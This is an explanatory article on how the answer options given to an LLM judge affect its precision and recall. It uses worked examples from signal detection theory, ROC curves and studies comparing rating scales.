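# Answer options for an LLM judge: balancing precision and recall, and scoring a neutral answer

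## LLM judges and the two kinds of error they make

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instructed to classify or grade a text. The text is usually another language model's output. Developers use LLM judges to count how often a model answers correctly, breaks a rule or makes something up. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes how these counts inform assessments of what a model can do and decisions about its release. The judge normally has to pick from a short, fixed list of answer options, such as "yes" and "no", or "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". The number of options, their wording and the treatment of any middle option all affect how many false alarms and misses the evaluation produces.

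People could do the grading instead, but they are slow and expensive. Simple automatic measures, such as counting the words that an answer shares with a model answer, are cheap but crude. RAND, the American research institute, says these two problems often hold up the evaluation of open-ended tasks. LLM judges are an imperfect compromise. According to the review of earlier work in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks, but judges also tend to favour text that they wrote themselves. Consistent judges can also disagree with people. In one case, two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

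### From prompt to verdict

Suppose a news company wants to know how often its model's summaries contain claims that the original article does not support. It takes 1,000 summaries and gives each one, with its article, to a judge under this prompt:

> Read the article and the summary. Does the summary contain any claim that the article does not support? Reply with one letter.
>
> A: Yes
>
> B: No

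Suppose a factory closes in March in a summary but in May in the source article, and the judge returns "A". Code then applies the scoring rule, which turns A into a positive verdict and B into a negative one, and counts the summary as having an unsupported claim. The code uses only the letter, so the count is the same whether the case was clear or nearly a toss-up for the judge.

Many working judges have a third option. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Its judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and returns A for correct, B for incorrect or C for not attempted. One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. An answer that names Weghorst but adds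 that van Dijk perhaps scored too should get a B, because the instructions treat any contradiction of the reference answer as incorrect, even a hedged one. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 of each kind, and disagreed with the judge on two. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) kept the three grades and revised the judge's instructions.

A scoring rule can also turn a judge's answers into numbers. In one judge prompt from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, "not at all" counts as 0, "neutral/mixed" as 1 and "yes" as 2.

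A "positive" verdict means that the property being looked for is present, as in a medical test, so it can be bad news, as it is in the summary example. Whoever sets up the evaluation chooses that property. The B for the answer about Weghorst and van Dijk is a negative verdict if the evaluation counts correct answers and a positive one if it looks for errors. Published work uses both conventions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines a positive as a correct response, while *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an incorrect one, so a "false positive" in one paper is a "false negative" in the other.

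### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

To find out how often a judge is wrong, someone must compare its verdicts with reference labels, which usually come from people. Suppose human readers check all 1,000 summaries and find an unsupported claim in 100. The judge flagged 90 of those 100, along with 45 of the 900 sound summaries.

| | Judge's verdict: positive | Judge's verdict: negative | Total |
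|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim present | 90 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN), or misses | 100 |
| No unsupported claim | 45 false positives (FP), or false alarms | 855 true negatives (TN) | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all items | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
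| Recall, or true positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 45 / 900 = 5% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 135 = 67% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.77 |
| F-beta | (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall) | 0.84 for β = 2; 0.70 for β = 0.5 |
| Youden's J | recall − false positive rate | 0.85 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the judge caught. Precision is the share of its flags that were right. The false positive rate is the share of sound summaries that the judge flagged, which is 5% here. It is easy to confuse with the share of flags that were wrong, which is 33% here. Some papers report the true negative rate, or specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate.

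F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. F-beta is a weighted version of F1. *Evaluation in IR* (University of Mannheim, 2020) gives a formula in which β = 1 treats precision and recall as equally important, a larger β favours recall, and a smaller β favours precision. Youden's J, which comes from medical testing, is 0 for a judge that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one.

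F1 leaves out the true negatives, so it depends on which class someone chose to call positive. If the company had asked instead whether the summary was fully supported, and the judge had made the same mistakes, F1 would be 0.97 rather than 0.77, while J would still be 0.85. Collot and colleagues favour J partly because it treats the two classes symmetrically. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can be high even when a judge catches nothing. It is 94.5% in the example, but a judge that answered "no" to every summary would still reach 90%.

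The choice of positive class can also make two similar findings look opposed. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs, with "valid" as the positive class. Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so their typical error was a false positive. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, the positive class was "violation", and false negatives outnumbered false positives for the judges Grok, Gemini and Fanar, though not for ChatGPT. In the worst configuration, Fanar's false negatives outnumbered its false positives by about twenty to one. In both findings, the judges' more common error was to accept bad text.

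An older result, close to the summary example, shows the same pattern. Yan's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* reviews a test in which GPT-3.5 recognised over 95% of the summaries that were consistent with their source but only 30–60% of the inconsistent ones. The 95% is a recall, the share of good summaries that the judge recognised, although Yan describes it as high precision. The precision would depend on how common the bad summaries were.

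### How the base rate changes precision

Recall and the false positive rate each look at one class only, so neither depends on how many positives there are. Precision mixes the classes. If b is the base rate,

precision = recall × b / (recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b)).

The same judge, with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, looks very different on three batches of 1,000 items:

| Base rate | Right flags | False alarms | Precision |
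|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 1% | 9 | about 50 | 15% |

Precision is lower in the bottom row because there are 990 sound items the judge could wrongly flag and only 10 real cases to find, not because the judge has got worse. Evaluators often test a judge on a set deliberately filled with positives, since rare behaviour is hard to collect at its natural rate. A precision of 95% on such a set is a poor guide to precision in use. Recall and the false positive rate carry over better, provided that the positives and negatives in the new material are about as hard to judge as those in the test set. Jain and colleagues, who rely on a similar assumption across different models' outputs, call it a strong one.

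### Why recall usually costs precision

The summaries can be ranked by how strongly they show signs of an unsupported claim, with the judge answering "yes" to those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off makes the judge less strict, so it flags every summary it flagged before and some more. Recall cannot fall, because the number of real cases is fixed at 100 and the judge still catches all those it caught before. Precision usually falls, because real cases are less common among the added summaries than among those already flagged. If a lower cut-off adds 40 summaries, of which 5 are real cases, recall rises from 90% to 95% and precision falls from 67% to 54%.

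That is only a tendency. *Precision-Recall*, a page in the documentation of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes a threshold so high that the next items admitted are all true positives, in which case precision rises along with recall. Precision falls only when the share of real cases among the new flags is lower than the precision so far. If the next five summaries in the example include four real cases, precision rises from 66.7% to 67.1%.

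The trade-off also holds only while the order of the cases stays the same. A better model, or a prompt that supplies missing information, can put more of the real cases near the top. A judge that caught 95 of the 100 real cases with only 20 false alarms would have higher recall and higher precision (83%) than the original. Its discrimination, meaning its ability to tell the two classes apart wherever the cut-off lies, would be better.

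Comparisons between real judges tend to mix differences in how often they reject with differences in how well they discriminate. Of the judges that Jain and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest true negative rate (53.5%) and the lowest true positive rate (83.8%). In other words, it caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback and wrongly rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback, while the typical judge caught under 25% and wrongly rejected under 4%. Jain and colleagues present this as a trade-off, and they are right about precision. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so roughly one in five of Gemini's rejections would be correct, compared with one in three for a judge that caught 25% and wrongly rejected 4%. But Gemini also discriminated better than the typical judge. Its J is 0.37, while a judge that catches under 25% of the invalid feedback cannot have a J above 0.25.

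### Three uses, and the errors each can bear

How much a false alarm or a miss matters depends on what someone does with the verdicts. They may want to find individual cases, estimate how common something is, or support a claim that a rate is at least or at most some figure.

When people read every flagged item, precision measures how much of their reading is useful, and recall measures how many of the violations reach them. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 items containing 83 policy violations. Judge A found 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B found 47 and raised 69. B scores higher on F1 and accuracy, but A scores higher on J, and Collot and colleagues call A the better judge. That is reasonable for their purpose, which is to compare models by how often they misbehave. For a team reading flags, choosing A means reading 64 more false alarms to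 catch 16 more violations, or four per violation. This is worthwhile if the violations are dangerous, but not if they are formatting slips. No single summary number can settle the choice, and Collot and colleagues advise looking at the underlying counts too.

Estimating a rate is more forgiving in one way, since it does not matter which items the judge gets wrong, and false alarms and misses can offset each other. They rarely cancel exactly. The share of items that a judge flags is, on average,

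measured rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate).

If a judge has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, it will measure a true rate of 10% as 13.5% and a true rate of 50% as 47.5%. The measured and true rates match at one third. Lee and colleagues derive the general rule that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones, with the crossing point set by the balance between its two error rates. The judge also understates differences between models. If two models have true rates of 10% and 20%, their measured rates are 13.5% and 22%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.5. The shrinkage factor is J (here 0.85), which is the main reason Collot and colleagues recommend it. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the estimate, so a judge with known error rates may be better for estimating rates than a slightly more accurate one that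 nobody has checked.

When a claim puts an upper or lower limit on a model's failure rate, one kind of judge error matters much more than the other. If the claim is that a model fails at most 2% of the time, missed failures are the main concern because they make the model look safer than it is. False alarms only make the claim harder to establish. Feng and colleagues build a statistical test for this situation, designed to limit the chance of certifying a model whose failure rate is too high. If the claim is that a model fails at least a certain percentage of the time, false alarms are the main concern, so a judge that flags only clear failures is useful even if it misses many others.

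Shen (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, uses a strict judge in just this way. A merge conflict arises when two programmers change the same lines of a program in different ways and someone has to reconcile the versions. Shen wanted to know how often language models produce an acceptable reconciliation. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares each candidate with what the developer actually did, and the positive verdict is "acceptable". Before using it, Shen ran it on 292 reconciliations by older merging tools that already had human labels:

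| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable according to people | 117 | 64 |
| Unacceptable according to people | 0 | 111 |

The judge's precision is 100% and its recall is 64.6%. It accepted 40% of the reconciliations where people accepted 62%, so its acceptance rate is a poor estimate of the true rate but a sound lower bound. With a false positive rate of zero, the measured rate equals recall times the true rate, so it can't exceed the true rate. When the judge accepted 27 of 49 resolutions by an OpenAI model on conflicts that needed real human judgment, Shen therefore reported about 55% as a conservative lower bound. The true rate could be much higher, about 85% if recall was still 64.6% on those conflicts.

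The weak point is that the judge may behave differently on new material. Shen checked it on the output of merging tools, and a language model's mistakes may look more convincing than theirs. Five of the language models' resolutions failed a mechanical check because the code did not parse or declared something twice, and the judge had accepted four of them. That undercuts Shen's statement that every acceptance is trustworthy. It weakens the lower bound less, because the bound holds as long as wrongly accepted resolutions do not outnumber wrongly rejected ones. The judge rejected a third of the acceptable resolutions in testing, so it could wrongly accept quite a few before the bound failed. The bound also covers only those 49 conflicts. For merge conflicts in general, sampling error alone would lower it to about 41%.

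Shen also reports that the language models beat the best of the older tools by 18 to 22 points under the same judge. The lower-bound argument doesn't support that figure, because lower bounds on two rates don't give a lower bound on the difference between them. If the judge were stricter with the tools' output than with the models', the real gap would be smaller.

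## How answer options act as cut-offs

A judge that returns only a letter still has a cut-off, but it is hidden. Psychologists had the same problem with people who had to say whether a faint tone or a dim light was present. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, separates how well an observer can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily the observer answers "yes". Much of the theory also applies to LLM judges.

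### Evidence, discrimination and strictness

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* starts with someone on a foggy street wondering whether a person is approaching. Footsteps, a trace of perfume and a vague outline combine into one number, the strength of the evidence. The number varies from one occasion to the next but is higher on average when someone is there. The observer says "yes" when the number passes a cut-off, which psychologists call the criterion.

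For the judge of news summaries, evidence is anything that suggests a summary contains an unsupported claim, such as a wrong closing date (strong evidence) or a loose paraphrase (weak evidence). Some faulty summaries will look better than some sound ones, so no cut-off avoids every error.

The standard model assumes that the evidence follows a normal distribution in each class, with the same spread in both. If the standard deviation is the unit and the average negative item sits at zero, the position of the average positive item measures discrimination. Its name is d′, or "d-prime". A judge with a d′ of zero can only guess. Recall and the false positive rate are enough to work out both d′ and the cut-off:

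d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

cut-off = −z(false positive rate)

The function z converts a share to a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A judge with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate has a d′ of 2.9 and a cut-off at 1.6. Some authors instead measure the cut-off from the midpoint between the two averages, which makes zero the neutral position.

Youden's J changes when the cut-off moves, so it separates discrimination from strictness less cleanly than d′ does. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a J of 0.37 in the test by Jain and colleagues, while a judge that caught 25% of the invalid feedback and wrongly rejected 4% of the valid feedback would have a J of 0.21. Yet d′ is about 1.1 for both. If the standard model holds, Gemini's higher J could come entirely from a stricter cut-off, so it is weaker evidence of better discrimination than it looks.

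### One judge, three operating points

Suppose a weaker judge, with a d′ of 2, reads the same 1,000 summaries, of which 100 contain an unsupported claim. It has three options. It answers "yes" when the evidence is above 1.5, "no" when it is below 0.5, and "neutral" in between. The normal distribution then gives these counts:

| Answer | Strength of evidence | Positives | Negatives | Share that are positive |
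|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | above 1.5 | 69 | 60 | 53% |
| Neutral | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24 | 218 | 10% |
| No | below 0.5 | 7 | 622 | 1% |

The working cut-off depends on how the scoring rule treats the 242 neutral answers. It is 1.5 if they count as negative and 0.5 if they count as positive. For comparison, the middle row below shows a judge with the same discrimination but only two options, which switches from "no" to "yes" at 1.0.

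| What counts as positive | Cut-off | Flags | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only | 1.5 | 129 | 53% | 69% | 7% |
| "Yes" from a two-option judge | 1.0 | 227 | 37% | 84% | 16% |
| "Yes" and "neutral" | 0.5 | 371 | 25% | 93% | 31% |

Discrimination is the same in all three rows, but precision in the last row is less than half that in the first. J is 0.62 for both ways of scoring the neutral answers, so it can't be used to choose between them. F1 is higher when only "yes" counts, at 0.60 compared with 0.39 when neutral answers count too.

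The neutral interval lies midway between the two averages, so it contains 24% of the positives and 24% of the negatives. A neutral answer therefore leaves the chance of an unsupported claim at the base rate of 10%. That is nine times the chance among the summaries marked "no", so treating "neutral" as "no" loses information.

The two-option judge also sorts the borderline summaries, but its output doesn't show which ones they are. Some of its 227 flags would have been neutral answers if it had been given a third option. Its cut-off isn't necessarily at 1.0 either. With three options, the evaluator can compare the answers with reference labels before choosing between two cut-offs, and can use one to find violations and the other to support a lower bound.

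Signal detection theory also gives the best place for a cut-off when the evaluator knows the base rate and the cost of each error. In terms of the base rate b, Landy's formula is

best cut-off = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − b)/b) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)].

In the example, if both errors are equally bad, the best cut-off is 2.1, which is stricter than any the three options allow because positives are rare. It would catch only 46 of the 100 faulty summaries, with 16 false alarms. The cut-off at 1.0 is best when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A prompt that only asks for "yes" or "no" gives neither the base rate nor how bad each error is, so there is little reason to expect the judge to use the best cut-off. People who know both tend to move their cut-off in the right direction but not far enough, according to Landy.

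### From rating scales to the ROC curve

There are k − 1 useful ways to divide k ordered options into "positive" and "negative". Each division gives a recall and a false positive rate, and plotting one against the other for all the divisions traces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Strict cut-offs are at the lower left of the curve and lenient ones at the upper right. A judge that better separates positives from negatives has a higher curve. In the example, the two scoring rules give two points on one curve, and the two-option judge gives a third point between them.

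Psychologists have long drawn these curves from confidence ratings, because it is quicker than asking people to repeat a test with a stricter or looser standard each time. Pollack, Norman and Galanter (1964), in *An efficient non-parametric analysis of recognition memory*, set out the method for memory tests. The participant sees a list of words and then rates old and new words from +3, certain that the word was on the list, to −3, certain that it was not. Pollack and colleagues illustrate it with 100 old and 100 new items:

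| Rating | Old items | New items | Old items accepted at this rating or higher | New items accepted at this rating or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 43 | 2 | 43% | 2% |
| +2 | 16 | 3 | 59% | 5% |
| +1 | 21 | 10 | 80% | 15% |
| −1 | 12 | 17 | 92% | 32% |
| −2 | 5 | 18 | 97% | 50% |
| −3 | 3 | 50 | 100% | 100% |

The last row accepts everything, so six ratings yield five informative points. Asking a participant only "old or new?" would have yielded one of them. Ratings can also be collected in two steps. *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice* (Kornbrot, 2005) analyses experiments in which participants chose between two answers and then rated their confidence from 1 to 100. Kornbrot combines the two responses into a single scale that runs from very sure of one answer to very sure of the other.

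The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures discrimination between positive and negative items without fixing a cut-off. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive item gives stronger evidence than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC in the memory example is 0.898, and a judge with a d′ of 2 has a true AUC of 0.92.

With few options, however, the usual way of calculating the area under the curve underestimates it, because it joins the known points with straight lines that run below the curve. For the judge in the example, the result is 0.84 with two options and 0.89 with three. An evaluator comparing those figures might conclude that the neutral option had improved the judge's discrimination, when it only added one more known point on the same curve. Fitting a smooth curve avoids this problem if its assumed shape is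 right.

An answer option adds a cut-off only if the judge uses it. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that has a five-point scale but only answers 3, 4 or 5. Its answers show two cut-offs instead of four.

### How well the model fits language models

If strictness and discrimination are separate, changing the instructions should be able to change one without changing the other. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested this by giving 13 models safe and unsafe requests. They treated a refusal as the positive answer and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Some prompts were vague ("prioritize safety"), some stated explicit conditions, and some added instructions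 for when the model was unsure.

Average d′ hardly changed between the vague prompts and those with a fallback, going from 2.36 to 2.41, while the cut-off, measured from the midpoint, fell from 0.51 to 0.36. A model at those averages would go from refusing about 75% of unsafe requests to 80%, and from 4.6% of safe ones to 5.8%. Differences in d′ came mostly from the choice of model. The three proprietary models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the result depends mainly on the ten open-weight models.

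LLM judges show a similar pattern, although grading a text is not quite the same task as refusing a request. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that longer prompts cut leniency from 81.3% to 52.4% at comparable accuracy.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a harder test of the theory. Three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in all. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Cacioli used the probability that a model assigned to its own answer as the strength of the evidence, and measured how well it separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The prediction was that temperature would move the cut-off without changing discrimination.

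Temperature changed both the cut-off and discrimination. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.15, whereas Cacioli had allowed for a change of at most 0.016. The models did not become more knowledgeable, since one fell from 59% to 34% correct on a set of trivia questions while its AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.86. Higher temperatures changed the answers themselves and spread out their probabilities, so right and wrong answers became easier to tell apart. A judge reads a fixed text, so temperature cannot change the item being judged, but it can change the reasoning that many judges write before answering, and so may still affect discrimination. An evaluator who wants a stricter judge should not expect to get one by adjusting the temperature.

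Another comparison in the same study fits the theory better. On the trivia questions, the versions of Llama 3 with and without instruction training had nearly equal discrimination, but their cut-offs differed by about half a standard deviation.

Cacioli also found that the evidence varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones in every condition, which breaks the assumption of equal spread. If the faulty summaries in the running example had a standard deviation of 1.6 instead of 1, the judge would answer "yes" to 62 of them, "neutral" to 20 and "no" to 17. Counting the neutral answers as positive would then raise recall to only 83% instead of 93%, with the same 218 extra false alarms.

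Unequal spread also makes d′ unreliable when it is calculated from a single cut-off. In this altered example, d′ would be 1.8 at the strict cut-off and 1.4 at the lenient one, although the judge and the summaries are the same. Comparing two judges by d′, as with Gemini and the typical judge, is therefore safer with several points on each curve. Cacioli's exact ratios may not apply to LLM judges, because the models tested were small and in effect graded only their own answers.

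The idea of a single line of evidence also has limits. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted a related model to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by 17 open-weight judges. The model gives each summary one quality value, each judge a severity that shifts all its cut-offs together, and each of the four rating criteria, such as fluency or consistency with the article, its own shift. The paper then measured how far the actual ratings were from the model's predictions.

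The model fit the LLM judges worst on consistency. About 75% of the consistency items fell in the less predictable half of all items, compared with 51% for human raters. Consistency is the quality closest to the running example, so the tidy counts in that example are best read as an illustration. Part of the misfit probably comes from giving each summary only one quality value. A fluent summary with a wrong date is good on one quality and bad on another, so no single position on the line describes it. A question about one property at a time is more likely to fit the model.

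### When a change of options also changes discrimination

Adding a neutral option may change the rest of the judge's behaviour. The cut-off for "yes" may move, as it does from 1.0 to 1.5 in the example. The judge may also interpret the question differently. To answer "Does the summary contain any unsupported claim?", it has to look for a single fault, but adding the option "partly" may lead it to weigh how much of the summary is sound. These are different kinds of evidence, and the judge may be better at assessing one than the other.

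Unsteady cut-offs are another possible cause. If the cut-off varies from item to item, its variation adds to the variation in the evidence. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in the cut-off, a true d′ of 2 would look like 1.8. Kornbrot points out that a simple two-choice test cannot separate the two sources of variation. A longer scale has more cut-offs to keep steady, so extra options could in principle make discrimination look worse.

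Experiments with people disagree on whether having more answer options makes performance worse. *The range of confidence scales does not affect the relationship between confidence and accuracy* (Tekin and Roediger, 2017) describes an earlier word-recognition test by Benjamin, Tullis and Lee, in which participants with four or eight options did worse than those with two. In *On the Measurement of Criterion Noise in Signal Detection Theory* (2013), Kellen, Klauer and Singmann defend their earlier doubts that variation in the cut-offs matters much for recognition memory. Tekin and Roediger found no reliable difference in d′ between scales of 4, 5, 20 and 100 points. But their participants first answered "old" or "new" and only then rated their confidence, so the main decision always had two options. Their result does not rule out worse performance when a longer scale replaces the old-or-new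 question.

For LLM judges, the evidence on scale length is less direct. Choi and colleagues use a model in which the chance of an answer at or above option k is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ))).

Here θ is the quality of the item, βₖ is the cut-off for that option, and α is discrimination, or how sharply the answers change around the cut-off. Reliability is the share of variation in the estimated quality scores that does not come from uncertainty in the estimates. For seven judges rating the naturalness of chat replies, moving from a three-point to a five-point scale raised reliability from between 0.57 and 0.87 to between 0.91 and 0.95. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain. Reliability can rise simply because finer answers give the statistical model more information, and a judge can be reliably wrong, so the gain does not prove better discrimination.

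The cut-offs on longer scales can also be out of order. *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* reports a survey of people's well-being in which up to 17% of the cut-offs were out of order with four options, 48% with six and 63% with eleven. When neighbouring cut-offs are out of order, the option between them is never the most likely answer, however strong or weak the evidence, so it adds little.

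Instructions about strictness can have side effects. When Cacioli told two models to answer conservatively, their cut-offs barely moved. Instead, the models refused to answer 8% to 11% of the questions, in effect adding a third option, and discrimination fell slightly.

### Neutral answers that are not on the line

Counting neutral answers as positive lowers the cut-off only if "neutral" means a middling amount of evidence, which it may not. Landy describes a rival family of theories, threshold models, in which the observer either detects the signal or does not. A judge might work this way when checking a factory's closing date, either detecting the mismatch or missing it. Its neutral answers would then be guesses spread over the summaries in which it had detected nothing.

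Labelled examples can distinguish the two cases. In the running example, 31 of the 871 summaries that did not get a "yes" are faulty. If the judge gave its neutral answers at random among those 871, about 4% of the summaries with a neutral answer would be faulty, the same share as among those with a "no". Under the standard model, 10% of the summaries with a neutral answer are faulty, and 1% of those with a "no".

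Other neutral answers fall outside the scale rather than in its middle. "Not attempted", the third grade in SimpleQA, describes an answer that makes no claim, rather than one halfway between correct and incorrect. Similarly, a model that asks the user to clarify a request is not reporting a medium level of danger. Gupta and Tanwisuth count clarifications as non-refusals when they calculate d′, but note that safety tests often score them as refusals. Clarifications made up about a third of all responses in their wider experiment, so how they are counted could considerably change how strict a model appears. Conflicting evidence can also produce neutral answers, even when there is plenty of evidence.

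The statistical model that Choi and colleagues use requires ordered options, so a set that includes an answer such as "cannot tell" may need one for unordered categories instead. Such answers also need a different remedy. If the judge answers "not enough evidence" because half the news article is missing, a more lenient prompt might make it guess, but it would need the rest of the article to check the claim.

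## Choosing how many options to offer

Each extra option gives the evaluator another possible cut-off, and gives the judge another boundary to keep steady. For its question about unsupported claims, the news company could choose any of these formats:

| Format | What the evaluator can adjust later | What the judge must tell apart | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options: yes, no | Nothing, without running the judge again | Enough evidence from too little | Toss-ups look the same as clear cases |
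| Three options: yes, neutral, no | Whether "neutral" counts as positive | Clear cases from borderline ones | The judge ignores "neutral", or uses it for several different things |
| Four options, no midpoint: clearly yes, probably yes, probably no, clearly no | Three cut-offs, one of them in the middle | Which side an item falls on, and how clearly | The judge uses only the outer answers, and items with too little information still land on a side |
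| Five to seven points | Four to six cut-offs | Neighbouring grades, such as 3 and 4 | The judge uses only a few of the grades |
| A score from 0 to 100 | Up to 100 cut-offs | Differences too small to define in words | Scores pile up on a few round numbers |

The gain in information shrinks quickly as options are added. For the judge with a d′ of 2, the area under the straight-line ROC curve rose from 0.84 with two options to 0.89 with three. It would reach only 0.90 with four and 0.91 with seven, assuming evenly spaced and perfectly steady cut-offs.

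Being able to move the cut-off can matter more. Suppose the four-option judge has its cut-offs at 0, 1 and 2. Counting only "clearly yes" as positive catches 50 of the 100 faulty summaries with about 20 false alarms, a precision of 71%. Counting everything except "clearly no" catches 98, with 450 false alarms. The three-option judge can't be as strict as the "clearly yes" setting, because its "yes" answers include 60 false alarms.

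### The arguments for two options and for more

Two options are enough for a question with a clear criterion, such as whether a summary gives the same closing date as the article. The results are also easy to interpret. Yan prefers yes-or-no answers where possible because recall and precision can be calculated directly from them, whereas it is hard to tell from a correlation with human ratings how well a judge will perform in use. One of Yan's examples is G-Eval, a method whose GPT-4 judge had an average correlation of 0.51 with human ratings. That figure doesn't show how many of the inconsistent summaries the judge would catch.

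Yan adds that yes-or-no answers improve the judge's performance. Results from a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot replies, give this some support. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, two, three or five options for stating its preference. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of replies, was 74.2% with two options, 73.2% with three and 70.0% with five. But every pair had a right answer, so the "equal" option on the longer scales was never correct. The result is weak evidence about material where the middle answer is sometimes true.

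An evaluator can also get precision and recall from a longer scale by picking a cut-off, so being able to calculate error rates directly from the answers is a weaker reason to use two options than it seems. The evaluator can move that cut-off after the judge has answered, which isn't possible with the hidden cut-off of a two-option judge.

Offering more options preserves more information and lets the team choose the cut-off later. This helps only if the judge uses the extra options consistently and the team has labelled examples to show the effect of each cut-off. However, an evaluator who chooses the cut-off after seeing the results can pick the one that makes the model look best.

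### Agreement with people on different scales

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of common scales. It uses 25 items from each of six benchmarks, on subjects ranging from toxicity and sentence similarity to summaries and chat replies. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored all 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100.

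For each item, Li and colleagues compared the average human score with the average model score. Their main measure was the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when the two sets of scores match exactly. It falls when the two sets rank the items differently or when one set is consistently higher. The table shows the average gap as a fraction of the scale's length.

| Scale | ICC between people and models | Average gap | ICC among people | ICC among models |
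|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 0.953 | 0.947 |

The 0–5 scale did best, though its lead over 0–100 was small. The 0–10 scale did worst, so shorter scales are not always better. Disagreement among the human raters seems to explain part of the poor result for 0–10, since they agreed with one another least on that scale, while the models agreed with one another most. Among the six men, the ICC fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, while among the six women it hardly changed.

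The ranking also varied by task and model. The 0–100 scale did best for sentence similarity (0.928 against 0.905 for 0–5), and the 0–10 scale did best for chat replies (0.570 against 0.517). The 0–5 scale came first for three of the six models and tied for first for a fourth, while the other two did better on 0–100.

The main limitation of Li and colleagues' experiment as a guide to the number of options is that raters could use fractions on every scale. A score of 3.7 out of 5 is the same as 74 out of 100, so the experiment compared ranges of numbers and does not show that six options beat 101. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* found slightly lower errors on 0–1 and 0–100 scales than on seven-point ones. Agreement with people is a poor reason to prefer either kind of scale until someone has tested both on the task at hand.

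Li and colleagues also converted each model's scores on the three scales to the same range and compared them. The average ICC was about 0.95 for toxicity but 0.74 for chat replies, where Mistral 7B's was only 0.48. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so part of the mismatch may be ordinary variation between runs. Still, an evaluator who changes the scale mid-project should rescore the old items instead of converting their scores.

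Another common test is how often judges agree. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on how chatbots use what they remember about a user, tried scales of 5 to 10 points on 30 samples with three judges. All three judges gave the same score to 40% of the samples on the five-point scale, 33% on the seven-point scale and 13% on the ten-point scale. Some of that drop is expected, because exact matches are rarer when there are more options. The spread of the scores relative to the scale's length is a fairer measure, and it rose only from 0.073 on five points to 0.088 on ten, with a peak of 0.113 on eight. These figures make five points a reasonable choice, but the trial didn't include shorter scales.

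### How many levels a judge really uses

A long scale is useful only as far as the judge can tell its levels apart. ELITR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of questions about recorded meetings, used a GPT-4 judge to score answers from 1 to 10. According to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue, 2026), the judge's scores fell into only three groups, corresponding to human scores of 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. The judge therefore gave similar scores to answers that people rated 6 and answers they rated 10.

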